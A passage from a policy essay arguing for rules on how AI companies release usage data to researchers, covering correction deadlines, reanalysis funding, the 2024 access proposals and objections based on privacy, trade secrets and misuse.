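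A better agreement would list the reasons a company may remove material, set a time limit for its review and send disputes to the intermediary. Researchers should always be free to reveal that the company removed something and whether their conclusions depend on it. METR secured this freedom in its separate assessment of Anthropic. Companies would lose some control over their public image and might respond by sharing only harmless data, so this guarantee works best when someone other than the company decides what researchers may study.

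### Answering errors and paying for checks

A company should respond to a documented claim of an error within a fixed time, say 60 days. It could correct the figure, explain why the criticism is wrong, or state what further work would settle the question. It should publish its response next to the original report and data file, and keep the old version available. The journal that published Study 329 took a decade to attach even a warning. The Seychelles confusion in the Economic Index needed only a sentence in the data file.

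Answering complaints by a deadline takes staff time, and a determined critic could flood a company with them, especially now that AI can write them. The company could apply the deadline only to complaints that identify a specific figure and include a calculation others can repeat, and it could ignore the rest.

Opening the data will not achieve much unless someone also pays for the time to reanalyze it. Five teams of doctoral students needed several hundred hours to reanalyze one German cancer trial, even with help from the people who had conducted it. Half of the proposals to use heart and metabolic data on one large platform had no funding, and only three of 89 papers from two platforms were reanalyses.

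AI companies could pay into a common fund run by the intermediary. For the most important claims, the fund should commission two teams, as Yale did for Medtronic's data, and publish their results even if they only confirm the original. This may waste money, since nearly all the reanalyses in the three audits of clinical trials reached the original conclusion. The fund should therefore concentrate on figures that governments or other researchers rely on, and on questions where the original method is weakest, such as misuse.

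### What has become of the 2024 proposals

Many of these rules build on two sets of proposals from August 2024, one from CDT and the other from Harrington and Vermeulen, who worked with support from the Mozilla Foundation. At the time, AI companies shared almost nothing about how people used their products.

| Proposal | Made by | Progress by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Help users donate chat histories | Both | Researchers have studied ChatGPT and Gemini histories |
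| Publish figures on use | Both | Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have done so |
| Test direct access for researchers | CDT | Anthropic has run one pilot with three groups |
| Stop companies from vetoing findings | CDT | Anthropic's pilot agreements mostly comply |
| Have an independent body decide access | Harrington and Vermeulen | EU law provides for it, but coordinators had approved no requests by mid-September |

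Companies have gone furthest with the proposals that leave them in control. Their usage reports still lack much of what CDT wanted. CDT suggested that companies ask experts in fields such as health, finance and elections what they need to know, then publish the answers. If someone fell ill after following a chatbot's advice, for example, health officials could ask how often people used it to diagnose that illness. Anthropic's pilot let outsiders ask questions, but in only three projects, and none focused on a field like these.

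Harrington and Vermeulen also describe a plan by the group OpenMined in which auditors write code using mock data and the developer runs it on the real system. Anthropic's pilot worked similarly, with WildChat as the practice data, except that the company reviewed the results before handing them over. The pilot took two years to appear, even in this limited form.

The 2024 proposals were mainly about getting access, which made sense when there was hardly any data to check. CDT asked companies to publish their methods, and Harrington and Vermeulen wanted stable, clearly labelled versions of models so that other researchers could repeat a test. But neither set out rules on denominators, classifier error rates or deadlines for corrections. The errors that outsiders have since found in released data, and the ones they could not rule out, make those rules more urgent.

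Harrington and Vermeulen were right to insist that researchers keep collecting their own data even if companies release more. They cite evidence from social media that independently collected data has been more accurate and up to date than the data companies provide through research tools. The donation studies of ChatGPT also show the value of a second source.

### General objections to releasing more

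Privacy is the best reason to limit release. People tell chatbots about their health, sex lives and employers, and CDT warns that users who fear exposure may stop seeking help that would benefit them. Researchers who receive images could even end up possessing child sexual abuse material, with serious legal consequences. These are strong arguments against publishing conversations, but they hardly apply to denominators, prompts, advance announcements or corrections, because none of these reveals what any user wrote.

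A company can also use privacy as an excuse. In 2021 Facebook shut down the NYU Ad Observer, a browser extension that volunteers used to share the political ads they saw, citing its privacy agreement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC replied that the agreement did not prohibit the project and objected to using privacy "as a pretext to advance other aims". Mozilla had independently audited the extension's privacy and security. An intermediary could test such privacy claims before a company used them to end a study.

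Trade secrets are a second concern. CDT describes how researchers in Berkeley trained a model on 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. The model reportedly cost about $300 to train and performed nearly as well as a leading OpenAI model. That is a good reason not to give competitors large collections of a chatbot's answers. A table of percentages is useless for that kind of copying, though a rival could use it to decide which customers to pursue. Publishing commercially sensitive figures rounded or a few months late would reduce that risk without hiding them permanently.

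Some details could help people misuse a model, so Anthropic's rule in the pilot, to withhold how users got past its safeguards, is a sensible starting point. The rule is less convincing if the company alone decides what counts as dangerous. Publishing how often safeguards fail may embarrass the company, but it does not show anyone how to defeat them. An auditor with access to the withheld material could check whether the company applied the rule consistently.

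Outsiders also make mistakes, and some have an interest in finding fault. Strauss misread the effect of splitting the sample, and two members of the Study 329 team had worked on the side of people suing GSK. Readers could identify these problems only because the outsiders had published their methods and declared their interests, so secrecy would not solve either one. Like companies, reanalysts should announce their plan, publish their code and answer criticism. A company that thinks a reanalysis is unfair can then show where it went wrong.

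The hardest objection to answer is that disclosure attracts criticism that silent companies escape. Anthropic's usage figures have faced more detailed scrutiny than Google's or Meta's, largely because Anthropic has published more of them. Partnership on AI's 2025 study of the same practices lists poorly aligned incentives among the obstacles to better reporting. Companies have also become less willing to take part in the Transparency Index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit their own reports in 2025, down from 74% in 2024.

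Rankings can give companies a reason to release usage data, but an overall score can hide a company's failure to do so. Google scored 41 in the index, slightly above average, with no points for usage data. Wan and colleagues suggest that the biggest companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. A separate ranking for usage data would at least prevent a company from making up for missing data with a well-written policy on something else.

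Only a legal minimum for disclosure would affect companies that do not care about rankings. It could require every large chatbot service to publish a short list of figures with their denominators, exclusions and error rates, and to submit to an audit. It should apply only to services that companies host themselves, because a developer that lets others download and run its model usually has no record of what they do with it. Exempting those developers would leave a gap in what the public knows about AI use. Partnership on AI finds that companies that host their own services can track how and why people use their models without compromising privacy, so they have much less excuse for publishing nothing.
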